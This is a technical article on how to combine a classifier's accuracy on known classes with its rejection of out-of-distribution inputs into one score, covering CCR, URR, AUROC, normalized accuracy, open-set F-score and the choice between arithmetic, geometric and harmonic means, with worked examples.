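# Combining in-distribution accuracy and out-of-distribution rejection into a single score

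## Classifiers that must also refuse unfamiliar inputs

A classifier is a program, usually trained on labelled examples, that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. In its plain form, it returns a class from the list whatever it receives. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, give the example of a digit classifier that receives a letter and returns one of its ten digits. A deployed system must therefore also refuse inputs that belong to none of its classes. Researchers can measure labelling and refusal separately, but they often merge the results into a composite score, meaning any single number computed from performance on both kinds of input.

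*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) presents a test for a customer-service assistant that handles 150 types of request, or intents, across ten domains such as banking, travel and cooking. The test consists of 23,700 short queries. For example, "Move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking" belongs to the transfer intent. A user who doesn't know what the assistant covers could easily type "How are my sports teams doing", which belongs to none of the 150.

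The dataset's test set has 4,500 queries that match an intent, 30 per intent, and 1,000 that match none. The 4,500 are known inputs, often called in-distribution (ID), because they come from classes that the developers trained the system to label. The 1,000 are unknown inputs, or out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which the assistant should refuse. Prevalence is the share of inputs that are unknown, here 1,000 of 5,500, or about 18%. That figure depends on how many such queries the researchers collected, and real users may send far more or far fewer. Prevalence also varies widely in image benchmarks. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests classifiers with 1,000 image classes on 45,000 known images. Its sets of unknown images include one of 5,879 and another of 49,000, which give prevalences of about 12% and 52%.

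The assistant's two kinds of mistake also affect the user differently. If it accepts an unknown query, it gives a completely wrong response or takes the wrong action. If it refuses a known one, the user sees a fallback message and can rephrase. Larson and colleagues consider refusing a known query the milder mistake.

### Confidence and the threshold

To decide which inputs to refuse, the system needs a measure of how well an input fits the classes on its list, called its confidence. A neural network computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the largest of these numbers is 0.94. With logits of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, it is 0.40. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified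 and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used this largest value as the confidence, and it remains the usual baseline.

The threshold is the confidence value below which the system refuses to answer. With a threshold of 0.6, the system labels the first of those two inputs and refuses the second.

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 0, −3 and −4 give the same 0.94 as 4, 1 and 0, although the evidence for the winning class is much weaker. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) traces this observation back to early work on character recognition. An unknown input can get high confidence because every other class fits it even worse. Some systems instead use the largest logit itself, which would separate the two cases (4 against 0). Any score can serve as confidence if known inputs tend to score higher than unknown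 ones.

### Two rates that pull against each other

Once someone has fixed a threshold *t*, two rates describe the result:

- Correct classification rate: CCR(*t*) = known inputs with the right label and a confidence of at least *t*, divided by all known inputs.
- Unknown rejection rate: URR(*t*) = unknown inputs with a confidence below *t*, divided by all unknown inputs.

The pair (CCR, URR) at one threshold is an operating point. Dhamija and colleagues introduced CCR in this form and reported it with the false positive rate, the share of unknown inputs that the system accepts (1 − URR). If the system never refuses, URR is zero and CCR equals the closed-set accuracy, which is the share of known inputs that the system labels correctly when it must answer every input.

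Suppose a small test has four known queries, with confidences of 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, and two unknown ones, with confidences of 0.60 and 0.30. The assistant picks the right intent for every known query except the one at 0.80.

| Threshold | CCR | URR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no refusals) | 3/4 | 0/2 |
| 0.35 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 0.50 | 2/4 | 1/2 |
| 0.65 | 2/4 | 2/2 |
| 0.90 | 1/4 | 2/2 |

Raising the threshold can only turn answers into refusals. URR rises with each unknown query that is newly refused, and CCR falls with each correctly labelled known query that is newly refused. If every known query had a higher confidence score than every unknown one, a threshold between the two groups would reject all the unknowns without lowering CCR. Here the known query at 0.40 scores below the unknown one at 0.60, so no threshold maximizes both rates. The query at 0.80 never counts towards CCR, whether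 the assistant mislabels it or refuses it, though the customer would presumably prefer the refusal.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the overlap without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random known input receives higher confidence than a random unknown one. The toy test has eight pairs of known and unknown queries, and the known query has higher confidence in seven, so the AUROC is 0.875. Correcting the wrong label at 0.80 would not change the AUROC, because it ignores class labels. For this reason, Bisgin and colleagues object to using AUROC to measure open-set performance.

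On real data, refusing more unknown inputs can sharply lower CCR. In one experiment by Bisgin and colleagues, the known classes were dog breeds and the unknown images came from distant categories such as vehicles, devices and food. A network with the softmax baseline had a closed-set accuracy of 0.678. Its CCR fell to 0.550 when it refused 90% of the unknown images, 0.319 at 99%, and 0.077 at 99.9%.

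Dhamija and colleagues found a sharper drop with a digit classifier that had to refuse Devanagari characters. Its CCR was 0.90 when it refused 90% of them and 0.08 when it refused 99%. They trained another network of the same design with letters as examples of what to refuse and a loss function designed for this purpose. Its CCR was still 0.97 when it refused 99%. The trade-off therefore depends on the system, and a better system can improve both rates at once. For any given system, one still has to choose how much CCR to give up for a higher refusal rate.

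### Unknown classes and covariate shift

Covariate shift is a change in the appearance of inputs whose class is still known, whether it comes from weather, a different camera or a new artistic style. The distribution of inputs P(X) changes while the relation of labels to inputs, P(Y | X), stays the same. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines it this way, and reserves the term semantic shift for the arrival of new classes. For a classifier trained only on clear photographs of animals, including dogs, a photograph of a dog in fog is an example of covariate shift and a photograph of a lorry is an example of semantic shift. Both may look quite unlike the training photographs, but only the dog has a correct label on the classifier's list.

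The usual aim is to accept the dog in fog and label it correctly. Zhang and colleagues argue that a blurry dog is still a dog, and that no human annotator would mark it as novel. Researchers have been slow to agree on this. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) criticized earlier studies for either leaving such inputs out of their tests or counting them as inputs to refuse, and *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) still found studies taking opposite positions.

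A covariate-shifted input normally counts as known, so refusing it is an error. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), notes exceptions in high-risk tasks such as medical image classification, where a cautious operator may want answers only on inputs that closely match the training data.

The distinction greatly affects measured performance. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly resampled pictures of the same classes to the known images, and the closed-set accuracy of a standard 1,000-class image classifier fell from 76.2% to 54.4%. With softmax confidence and the harder unknown images, AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other detectors in the study also lost more than ten points. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) examined seven ways of computing confidence and found that, for all of them, thresholds that rejected a large share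 of unknown-class images also rejected many shifted images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

On some benchmarks, a high AUROC doesn't show whether the detector responded to new classes or to a change in how the pictures look. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, note that both change together when a test pairs a classifier of everyday objects with unknown pictures from a separate collection of scenes.

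### Why people want one number

Choosing between two systems doesn't require a combined score when one has both higher accuracy on known inputs and a higher refusal rate on unknown ones. Larson and colleagues compared BERT, a large pre-trained language network, with a smaller network that works on ready-made sentence representations. When both used a confidence threshold, BERT scored 96.2% on known queries and refused 52.3% of the unknown ones, while the smaller network scored 93.4% and refused 49.1%.

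The researchers also tried another method of refusal, training each network with a 151st class made of unwanted queries. BERT then identified the intent of 96.9% of known queries and caught 40.3% of unknown ones, while the smaller network scored 93.5% and 47.4%. On the test set, BERT got about 153 more known queries right, and the smaller network caught 71 more unknown ones. Choosing between them requires deciding how much a correctly classified known query is worth relative to a caught unknown one. Every composite score includes such a weighting, even if its users have never thought about it.

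The demand for a single score comes partly from tuning. Bisgin and colleagues tested 96 combinations of settings for one refusal method on each of nine pairings of network and test protocol. A computer can pick the best of those hundreds of results only if each is a single value. *COSTARR* (2025), a paper on a refusal method, describes a more practical motive for a score called operational open-set accuracy, which is that engineers want to know a system's overall accuracy before they deploy it. Public rankings also create demand. Zhang and colleagues maintain a leaderboard for a benchmark that supports 40 methods, and their main results report AUROC for detection and closed-set accuracy in separate columns.

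The choice of metric matters a good deal. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) reports eight numbers for each method. One method has a closed-set accuracy of 97.0%, an AUROC of 94.7%, an operational open-set accuracy of 88.3%, and a CCR of 64.6% at the threshold where it accepts 1% of unknown inputs.

Several research fields study this problem, with different conventions. In open-set recognition, a classifier must label known classes and detect unknown ones, and benchmarks usually split the classes of a single dataset into the two groups. OOD detection benchmarks typically treat one whole dataset as known and draw the unknown inputs from others. Yang and colleagues consider the two essentially the same task, and Wang and colleagues found that methods that do well in one tend to do well in the other. AUROC is common in both fields, while open-set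 researchers also use the area under the OSCR curve, which plots CCR against the share of unknowns accepted. Out-of-scope intent detection is the equivalent task for dialogue systems such as the assistant with 150 intents.

Universal domain adaptation adds covariate shift to the task. A system learns from labelled data in one domain, such as product photographs, and must then work in another, such as snapshots, where some of the classes may be new. Papers on this task often report the H-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on known inputs and accuracy at refusing unknown ones. Generalized zero-shot learning uses a related two-part score for a different task. Systems must label inputs from classes missing from training, using side information such as written descriptions, so the second part of the score measures labelling rather than refusal.

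### Three systems to compare

Consider three invented systems, each at one fixed threshold. The last two columns translate the rates into counts.

| System | CCR | URR | Correct answers per 1,000 known inputs | Unknown inputs accepted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 900 | 500 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 700 | 320 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.95 | 500 | 50 |

System A handles known inputs well but accepts half of the unknown ones. System C rejects nearly all unknown inputs but fails on half of the known ones. System B falls between them on both rates. No system in the table beats another on both, so the rates alone do not produce a ranking. They also omit details a buyer would want, such as how many of C's 500 failures are refusals and how many are wrong labels.

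Which of the three classifiers is best depends on how it will be used. Someone sorting holiday photographs might prefer A, since a stray picture in the wrong album does little harm. A bank whose assistant moves money might prefer C and accept the complaints. B could suit an operator who wants neither rate to fall too low. The common ways of averaging the two rates also give different winners.

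## Measuring accuracy and rejection before combining them

The figures for systems A, B and C are comparable because every row uses CCR for known inputs and URR for unknown ones. Published scores are less uniform, because "accuracy on known inputs" has at least four meanings. The meaning used can determine which system ranks first, even before anyone chooses a mean or a weight.

### Four meanings of accuracy on known inputs

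Suppose a tester runs a classifier on 1,000 known inputs with a fixed confidence threshold. For each input, the tester records whether the classifier's preferred label is right and whether its confidence reaches the threshold.

| | Label right | Label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 800 | 60 | 860 |
| Refused | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The same classifier rejects 70% of unknown inputs, so its URR is 0.70. The harmonic mean of two numbers *a* and *b* is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). The table shows the harmonic mean of URR and each version of accuracy.

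| Convention | Calculation | Value | Harmonic mean with URR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set accuracy | 850/1,000 | 0.850 | 0.768 |
| CCR | 800/1,000 | 0.800 | 0.747 |
| Acceptance rate | 860/1,000 | 0.860 | 0.772 |
| Accuracy among accepted inputs | 800/860 | 0.930 | 0.799 |

The composite varies by five points although the classifier's behaviour is the same in every row. This is more than a minor nuisance because the composite doesn't change in the same way for every system. A second classifier, also with a URR of 0.70, accepts 770 known inputs with the right label and 20 with the wrong one. It rejects 110 that it would have labelled correctly and 100 that it would have mislabelled.

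| Convention | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set accuracy | **0.768** | **0.780** |
| CCR | **0.747** | **0.733** |
| Acceptance rate | **0.772** | **0.742** |
| Accuracy among accepted inputs | **0.799** | **0.815** |

The second classifier scores higher under closed-set accuracy and accuracy among accepted inputs, while the first scores higher under the other two. A reader who sees only "H-score" in a results table can't tell which comparison the researchers made.

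### Matching the convention to the use

CCR suits an operator who wants to know how many legitimate requests get a correct answer without human help. It counts a refusal and a wrong label as equal failures, so it penalizes a cautious system heavily.

Closed-set accuracy is useful for comparing classifiers before anyone has designed the refusal step. It is also useful when refused inputs go to a reviewer who sees the suggested label, since a correct label helps the reviewer even after a refusal. The acceptance rate gives the reviewer's workload, and here 14% of known inputs go to the reviewer.

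Accuracy among accepted inputs matters to someone who acts on the answers without checking them. But that person also receives answers to unknown inputs, which the 0.930 leaves out. If 250 unknown inputs arrived along with the 1,000 known ones, the classifier would accept 75 of the unknown inputs. Only 800 of its 935 answers would then be right, an accuracy of 0.856.

For a composite score, CCR is the safest default, because the other three conventions can give a useless system a high score. If the threshold is above every confidence value, the system refuses every input. Its URR is 1 and its closed-set accuracy is still 0.85, so the harmonic mean rises to 0.919. Accuracy among accepted inputs has a similar flaw. If the system accepts only one input and labels it correctly, both components equal 1. The acceptance rate falls when the system refuses too much, but it ignores labels, so a system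 that separates known from unknown inputs perfectly and then labels at random gets a perfect score. With CCR, refusing everything gives a composite of zero, and random labels keep the score low.

### Known inputs that the classifier would mislabel

All four conventions leave open what the system should do with the 150 known inputs that it cannot label correctly. A conventional detection test counts accepting them as a success because they belong to known classes. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, argue that the system should refuse them. They say the right decision depends on the classifier, and the system should accept the inputs that the classifier labels correctly and refuse all others. The system should therefore refuse every unknown input, since no label on the list is right for it.

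The rule also determines how to handle covariate shift. The system should accept a picture of a dog in fog if the classifier labels it a dog, and reject it if the classifier labels it a wolf. Researchers who want to accept all such pictures are in effect assuming that the classifier gets every one right, and those who want to reject them all are assuming that it gets every one wrong.

In the worked case, the classifier should accept 850 known inputs and refuse 150. It accepts 800 of the 850, or 94.1%, and wrongly accepts 60 of the 150, or 40%. CCR is closed-set accuracy times the first of these rates, the share of correctly labelled inputs accepted, which gives 0.85 × 0.941 = 0.80. CCR therefore reflects the quality of both the labels and the refusals, while the model-specific rates measure only the refusals.

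This view also changes where testers put the threshold. Detection studies often choose the one that accepts 95% of all known inputs and then report how many unknown inputs get through. A classifier with a closed-set accuracy of 0.85 labels only 850 of 1,000 known inputs correctly, so accepting 950 means accepting at least 100 mislabelled ones. Averly and Chao instead require the system to accept 95% of the correctly labelled known inputs. They found that mislabelled inputs normally have lower confidence than correctly labelled ones, so testers can raise the threshold and reject more unknown inputs while still accepting 95% of the correctly labelled ones. They also found that the softmax baseline caught mislabelled inputs well, often better than more advanced detectors.

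Model-specific rates can make a very poor classifier look excellent, because the inputs that should be refused depend on the classifier. A classifier that labels 10% of known inputs correctly, accepts exactly those and refuses everything else makes no refusal errors, although its CCR is 0.10. A composite built on these rates therefore also needs closed-set accuracy or CCR. The rates also suit some operators better than others. A team that sends refused inputs to annotators to discover new classes wants few known inputs among them, whether or not the classifier would have labelled them correctly.

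### Averaging by class or by input

Each of these rates can be an average over inputs or over classes. Micro-averaging gives every input the same weight. Macro-averaging computes the rate within each class and then takes the mean, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

Suppose the 1,000 known inputs are bank queries, of which 900 ask for a balance and 100 report fraud. The assistant accepts and correctly labels 765 of the balance queries (0.85) and 35 of the fraud reports (0.35). CCR is 0.80 when averaged over inputs and 0.60 when averaged over classes. With a URR of 0.70, the harmonic mean of CCR and URR is 0.747 using the input average and 0.646 using the class average.

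The average by input measures performance on a typical query, provided the test has the same mix of classes as real traffic. The average by class better reveals failure on a rare but important class. The two averages are equal on a balanced test, such as the one with 30 queries for each of 150 intents.

A more drastic choice is to treat all unknown inputs as one extra class and report a single accuracy over all the classes, including the extra one. Some systems produce output in this form, such as the classifier in *Bayesian Embeddings for Few-Shot Open World Recognition* (Willes, Harrison and colleagues, 2021), which gives a probability to each class it knows and one more to "novel class". After each prediction, the classifier receives the true label and, if the class was new, adds it to the classes it knows.

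The extra class is convenient for a program, but averaging by class then almost removes rejection from the score. With 150 known classes, URR gets a weight of 1/151. If CCR is 0.80 in every class and URR is 0.70, the average is 0.799. If the system stops rejecting unknown inputs and CCR stays the same, the average only falls to 0.795. Averaging by input gives URR a weight equal to the prevalence of unknown inputs, which is about 18% in the intent test, and the same failure lowers the score from 0.782 to 0.655. If the classifier keeps learning new classes, URR's weight in a class average would shrink during the test.

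Willes and colleagues measure novelty detection separately, using the H-measure, which is unrelated to the H-score despite the similar name. They chose it over AUROC because AUROC implicitly weights errors differently for different classifiers.

### Open-set F-score and Youden's index

Some composites start from the counts that ordinary multi-class classification uses. For a known class *i*:

- True positives (TP) are inputs of class *i* that the system accepts and labels *i*.
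- False positives (FP) are all other inputs that it labels *i*, including unknown ones.
- False negatives (FN) are inputs of class *i* that it refuses or labels as something else.
- True negatives (TN) are all remaining inputs.

The open-set F-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall over the known classes. With counts pooled over classes, precision is ΣTP/(ΣTP + ΣFP), the share of the system's answers that are right, and recall is ΣTP/(ΣTP + ΣFN), which equals CCR. Youden's index is recall plus the true negative rate of the known classes, TN/(TN + FP), minus 1. Neither formula includes URR, and accepting an unknown input affects the scores only by adding a false positive to some known class.

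*OpenAUC* (2022), a paper on metrics for open-set recognition, proves that this indirect route can fail. Its Proposition 1 concerns any metric that ignores the unknown class's own true positives, false negatives and false positives. Suppose a system refuses an unknown input and accepts a known input with the wrong label. If it instead refuses the known input and gives that wrong label to the unknown one, the false positive moves from the known input to the unknown one, and the known input is still a false negative. The counts for every known class stay the same, so the metric doesn't change.

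The next table combines the 1,000 known inputs from the worked case with 50 unknown ones. Youden's index is calculated from pooled counts for ten known classes.

| | Before | After 35 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Known, accepted with the right label | 800 | 800 |
| Known, accepted with the wrong label | 60 | 25 |
| Known, refused | 140 | 175 |
| Unknown, refused | 35 | 0 |
| Unknown, accepted | 15 | 50 |
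| Open-set F-score | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| Youden's index | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| URR | 0.70 | 0 |

The system has lost all ability to refuse unknown inputs, and neither score has moved.

The proposition requires the known classes to have at least as many false positives as there are refused unknown inputs. This condition is slightly too weak. The guarantee needs at least as many mislabelled, accepted known inputs as refused unknown ones, because each exchange uses up one of those known inputs. The false positives also include unknown inputs that the system had already accepted, which can't be used in an exchange. Suppose the system refuses 70 of 100 unknown inputs, accepts the other 30, and accepts 60 known inputs with the wrong label. There are then 60 + 30 = 90 false positives, so the proposition's condition holds. But the exchanges stop after 60, with 10 unknown inputs still refused. Accepting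 all 100 unknown inputs would create at least 100 false positives, so the counts couldn't stay the same.

The system gives 800 right answers and 75 wrong ones both before and after the exchanges, so someone who considers all wrong answers equally harmful has no reason to prefer either version. On Averly and Chao's view, the system should refuse both inputs in each exchange anyway. But giving both versions the same score is a serious fault if the score is meant to show how well a system refuses unfamiliar inputs, or if answering an unknown input is the more dangerous mistake.

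A more common problem is that when a test has few unknown inputs, failing to reject them lowers these scores only slightly. If the classifier in the table starts accepting all 50 unknown inputs, with no change on the known ones, its F-score falls from 0.853 to 0.838. With 1,000 unknown inputs, the same failure lowers it from 0.741 to 0.559. With 50 unknown inputs, Youden's index falls only from 0.792 to 0.788, because an accepted unknown input is a false positive for one class and a true negative for the other nine.

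The F-score is similarly insensitive in the results on bird photographs in *OpenAUC*. The paper divides the unknown species into easy, medium and hard groups by how much they differ from the known ones. For a network with the softmax baseline, AUROC fell from 79.7% on the easy group to 66.9% on the hard group, while the pooled F-score rose from 69.0% to 70.8% and the class-averaged F-score fell only from 67.4% to 66.6%. Each F-score was computed at its best threshold, which may have hidden some of the difference, and precision also depends on how many unknown images a group contains. For a stronger network, the class-averaged F-score fell from 82.6% to 78.3%, but AUROC fell by 12 points.

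Youden's index has an older, simpler form for two-way tests, which adds the success rates on the two groups and subtracts 1. For known versus unknown inputs, this is the acceptance rate plus URR minus 1. It falls from 0.56 before the exchanges to −0.175 after them, so this version does reflect the loss. Anyone quoting "Youden's index" should therefore say which version they used.

### Normalized accuracy

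Normalized accuracy looks like the obvious repair, since it is a weighted mean of "accuracy on known samples" (AKS) and "accuracy on unknown samples" (AUS), with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

NAcc = λ · AKS + (1 − λ) · AUS

The definitions in *OpenAUC* do not match these names very well. AKS is Σ(TP + TN) divided by Σ(TP + TN + FP + FN) over the known classes, so it counts true negatives. With many classes, nearly every input is a true negative for nearly every class, so AKS is close to 1 even for a mediocre system. AUS is the precision of the refusals, which is the number of refused unknown inputs divided by the number of all refused inputs. URR divides the same count by the number of all unknown inputs.

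According to Proposition 2, for many systems there is another with a higher normalized accuracy that accepts every unknown input. This holds when the known classes have at least as many false negatives as there are refused unknown inputs, and the system refuses more unknown inputs than known ones. The proof again works by exchanges, each of which takes one refused unknown input and one refused known input and has the system accept both under the known input's correct label. AKS does not change, because the new true positive makes up for the lost true negative. AUS rises, because the refused inputs include more unknown than known ones, so removing one of each increases the proportion that are unknown.

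The classifier rejects 175 of the 250 unknown inputs and 140 of the 1,000 known ones. It has 200 false negatives, so both conditions hold.

| | Before | After 140 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| CCR | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| URR | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| AKS (ten classes) | 0.973 | 0.973 |
| AUS | 0.556 | 1 |
| NAcc, λ = 0.5 | 0.764 | 0.987 |
| Plain mean of CCR and URR | 0.75 | 0.54 |

Normalized accuracy rises by 22 points while the system goes from refusing 70% of unknown inputs to refusing 14%. Contrary to the proposition, the exchanges stop before the refusal rate for unknown inputs reaches zero. Each exchange uses up a refused known input, and the second condition guarantees that these run out first. Here the system still refuses 35 unknown inputs when no refused known inputs remain. If it accepted those 35 too, it would refuse nothing, and AUS would be 0/0. The proof therefore supports the weaker claim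 that normalized accuracy can rise as the system accepts more unknown inputs.

The weaker claim fits the experiments. On two of the image benchmarks in *OpenAUC*, the system refused very few unknown images at the threshold with the best normalized accuracy. This is expected of a score that includes the precision of refusals, because a system that refuses only the most obvious cases rarely refuses a known input by mistake.

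By contrast, each exchange raises a plain weighted mean, λ · CCR + (1 − λ) · URR, only if λ is greater than the share of known inputs in the test, N_k/(N_k + N_u), where N_k and N_u are the numbers of known and unknown inputs. This is because each exchange adds 1/N_k to CCR and takes 1/N_u from URR. In the example the share is 0.8, so the mean falls with λ = 0.5 and stays at 0.78 with λ = 0.8.

A system that accepts every unknown input has a URR of zero, so its plain weighted mean cannot exceed λ. With equal weights it scores at most 0.5, below the original 0.75. The classifier in the worked case would gain from switching refusal off only if λ were above 0.933. Proposition 2 is therefore not an argument against weighted means of CCR and URR in general, but it is a good reason to check how a paper defines its "accuracy on unknown samples".

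### Adding or multiplying closed-set accuracy and AUROC

Many papers report both closed-set accuracy, for classification, and AUROC, for rejection. Neither needs a threshold. But closed-set accuracy doesn't depend on confidence, and AUROC doesn't depend on whether the predicted class is correct, so no sum, product or other function of the two can show whether the correct predictions are the confident ones.

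In the small test with four known queries and two unknown ones, the assistant had a closed-set accuracy of 0.75 and an AUROC of 0.875, and it gave its one mislabelled query a confidence of 0.80. Suppose another system assigns the same labels but swaps two confidences, giving 0.40 to the mislabelled query and 0.80 to the correctly labelled one that had 0.40. Closed-set accuracy is still 0.75 because the labels are the same, and AUROC is still 0.875 because the set of confidences for known queries is the same. The sum is therefore 1.625 and the product 0.656 for both systems. At a threshold of 0.65, both systems refuse the two unknown queries, but CCR is 0.50 for the original system and 0.75 for the new one.

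*OpenAUC* generalizes this in Proposition 3, which claims that for any system with closed-set accuracy and AUROC below 1, a worse system exists with the same two values, and hence the same sum, product or any other combination of them. The proof takes an unknown input whose confidence is below that of a correctly labelled known input and above that of a mislabelled one, then swaps the confidences of the two known inputs. Not every imperfect system has three such inputs. The original system in the small test does not, because its only mislabelled query has higher confidence than both unknown ones. In larger tests, the requirement is easy to meet.

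At a single threshold, the same closed-set accuracy and acceptance rate can give different CCRs. In the worked case with 1,000 known inputs, the classifier would mislabel 150 inputs and refuses 140, and 90 inputs belong to both groups. If the groups did not overlap, 290 inputs would fail and CCR would be 0.71. If the classifier would have mislabelled every input it refused, CCR would be 0.85.

The published results on the bird photographs are an example. On the hard group, a method called GCPL had a closed-set accuracy of 82.5% and an AUROC of 73.4%, while another method, ARPL+, had 85.9% and 72.1%. ARPL+'s sum is 2.1 points higher. But on the OpenAUC metric, which counts a known input's rank only if its label is right, the two methods were nearly equal, at 66.7% and 66.8%. GCPL's mistakes evidently fell more often than ARPL+'s on inputs that it ranked low anyway.

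Closed-set accuracy and AUROC are still useful as separate columns because they help an engineer decide whether to work on the classifier or the detector. A combined score should start from a quantity, such as CCR, that is based on both the label and the confidence for the same input.

### A harmonic mean without any detection

Research on prompt tuning for vision-language models usually reports a harmonic mean that does not include out-of-distribution detection. Vision-language models such as CLIP classify a picture by comparing it with a short text for each class, so they can handle classes for which they have no labelled pictures. Prompt tuning adapts such a model by using pictures from a set of "base" classes to learn a few numerical tokens that go into those texts. Researchers then test the model on the base classes and on a set of "new" classes, and report the harmonic mean of the two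 accuracies.

As in generalized zero-shot learning, the model must assign pictures to the new classes rather than reject them. In the standard test, however, it chooses only among the classes in the picture's own group, either base or new, whereas a deployed model would also have to determine the group.

In *OpenworldAUC*, Hua, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove that for any such model there is a worse one with the same harmonic mean. Suppose a model scores a picture of a cat 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", which are base classes, and 4 for "lynx", which is a new class. If the score for "lynx" rises to 6, the model still correctly picks "cat" over "dog" in the standard test, but it picks "lynx" when all three names are on the list. If the same kind of change were made to every picture in both groups, a model with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.70 would keep its harmonic mean of 0.747 but get nothing right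 on the combined list.

Measuring accuracy on the combined list takes detection into account again, because a picture that the model assigns to the wrong group counts as an error. Hua and colleagues object that this overall accuracy depends on the ratio of base to new pictures, which is usually unknown before deployment. They also reject adding AUROC to the two separate accuracies, for much the same reason as with closed-set accuracy. If the model assigns a picture to the wrong group and also mislabels it within its own group, it gets only one picture wrong. If those two errors fall on different pictures, it gets two wrong, but the sum is the same. A simpler remedy is to keep the harmonic mean but compute each group's accuracy with the full list of classes available. Both accuracies then include detection errors, and neither depends on the ratio of the groups.

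## Choosing a mean: arithmetic, geometric, harmonic or minimum

Averaging a CCR and a URR sounds like a routine step, but systems A, B and C finish in a different order depending on the kind of average. Writing *a* for CCR and *b* for URR, the four usual candidates are:

- Arithmetic mean: (*a* + *b*)/2
- Geometric mean: √(*ab*)
- Harmonic mean: 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*)
- Minimum: whichever of *a* and *b* is lower

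All four belong to one family, the power means:

M_p = ((*a*^p + *b*^p)/2)^(1/p)

The power mean of the two rates is the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p approaches −∞. When the two rates are positive and different, a lower p gives a lower score, so the minimum is the lowest of the four, followed by the harmonic, geometric and arithmetic means. If the two rates are equal, all four give the same score.

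| System | CCR | URR | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.700 | 0.671 | 0.643 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.680 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.95 | **0.725** | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.500 |

The arithmetic mean ranks C first and B last, while the harmonic mean ranks B first, more than three points ahead of C. Under the geometric mean they nearly tie, at 0.6899 for B and 0.6892 for C, and C scores higher than B for any p above about 0.02. B's score barely changes across its row because its two rates are nearly equal.

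The harmonic mean equals the arithmetic mean minus (*a* − *b*)²/(2(*a* + *b*)), a deduction for imbalance between *a* and *b*. The deduction is 0.070 for C and 0.0001 for B.

The same reversal occurs in published results. *Mixture-of-Experts for Open Set Domain Adaptation* (2023) compares methods for adapting a classifier from one domain, or style of picture, to another that also has new classes. One of its tests uses Office-Home, a collection of pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object, and adapts classifiers from art to clip art. In this test, the method OVANet scored 42.6% on known classes and 81.4% on unknown ones, while the method STA scored 60.0% and 56.2%. OVANet has the higher arithmetic mean (62.0% to 58.1%) and geometric mean (58.9% to 58.1%), but STA has the higher harmonic mean (58.0% to 55.9%), which is the only one of the three that the paper reports.

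### How much accuracy a point of rejection is worth

Each mean implies a rate of exchange between the two abilities. Suppose URR rises by a small amount. How far could CCR fall before the score dropped below where it started? The answer is the ratio of the score's two slopes. The slope of M_p with respect to *a* is proportional to *a*^(p−1), and the slope with respect to *b* is proportional to *b*^(p−1), with the same factor in front of both. Dividing the slope for *b* by the slope for *a* gives the value of one point of *b* in points of *a*:

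(*a*/*b*)^(1−p)

This is 1 for the arithmetic mean, *a*/*b* for the geometric mean and (*a*/*b*)² for the harmonic mean.

| One point of URR is worth, in points of CCR | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| at system A | 1 | 1.80 | 3.24 |
| at system B | 1 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| at system C | 1 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

Under the minimum, only the lower of the two rates affects the score, so A's score improves only if its URR rises, and C's only if its CCR rises.

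*Recall and Refine* (2024), a paper on open-set domain adaptation, describes the harmonic mean as "equally weighting" the two abilities. The formula is symmetric, so swapping the two rates leaves the score unchanged, but the rates have equal weight only when they are equal. A developer can raise system A's harmonic mean by giving up three points of CCR for each point of URR gained, and system C's by giving up as many as 3.6 points of URR for each point of CCR gained.

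The rate applies only to small changes, because it shifts as CCR and URR change. If A's URR rises from 0.50 to 0.60, its CCR can fall from 0.90 to 0.692 without changing the harmonic mean of 0.643. That is about 21 points of accuracy for ten of rejection, or roughly two to one, compared with a rate of more than three to one at the starting values.

Larger trades are easier to judge from contours, which are curves of equal score on a chart with CCR on one axis and URR on the other. The arithmetic mean has straight contours. The contours of the geometric mean bend towards the corner where both rates are zero, those of the harmonic mean bend more sharply, and those of the minimum are right angles. For each mean, the table follows the contour through system B and gives the CCR another system would need to equal B's score.

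| URR of the other system | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.880 | 0.780 | 0.700 | 0.580 | 0.430 |
| Geometric | 0.952 | 0.793 | 0.700 | 0.595 | 0.501 |
| Harmonic | impossible | 0.811 | 0.700 | 0.606 | 0.542 |
| Minimum | impossible | impossible | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.680 |

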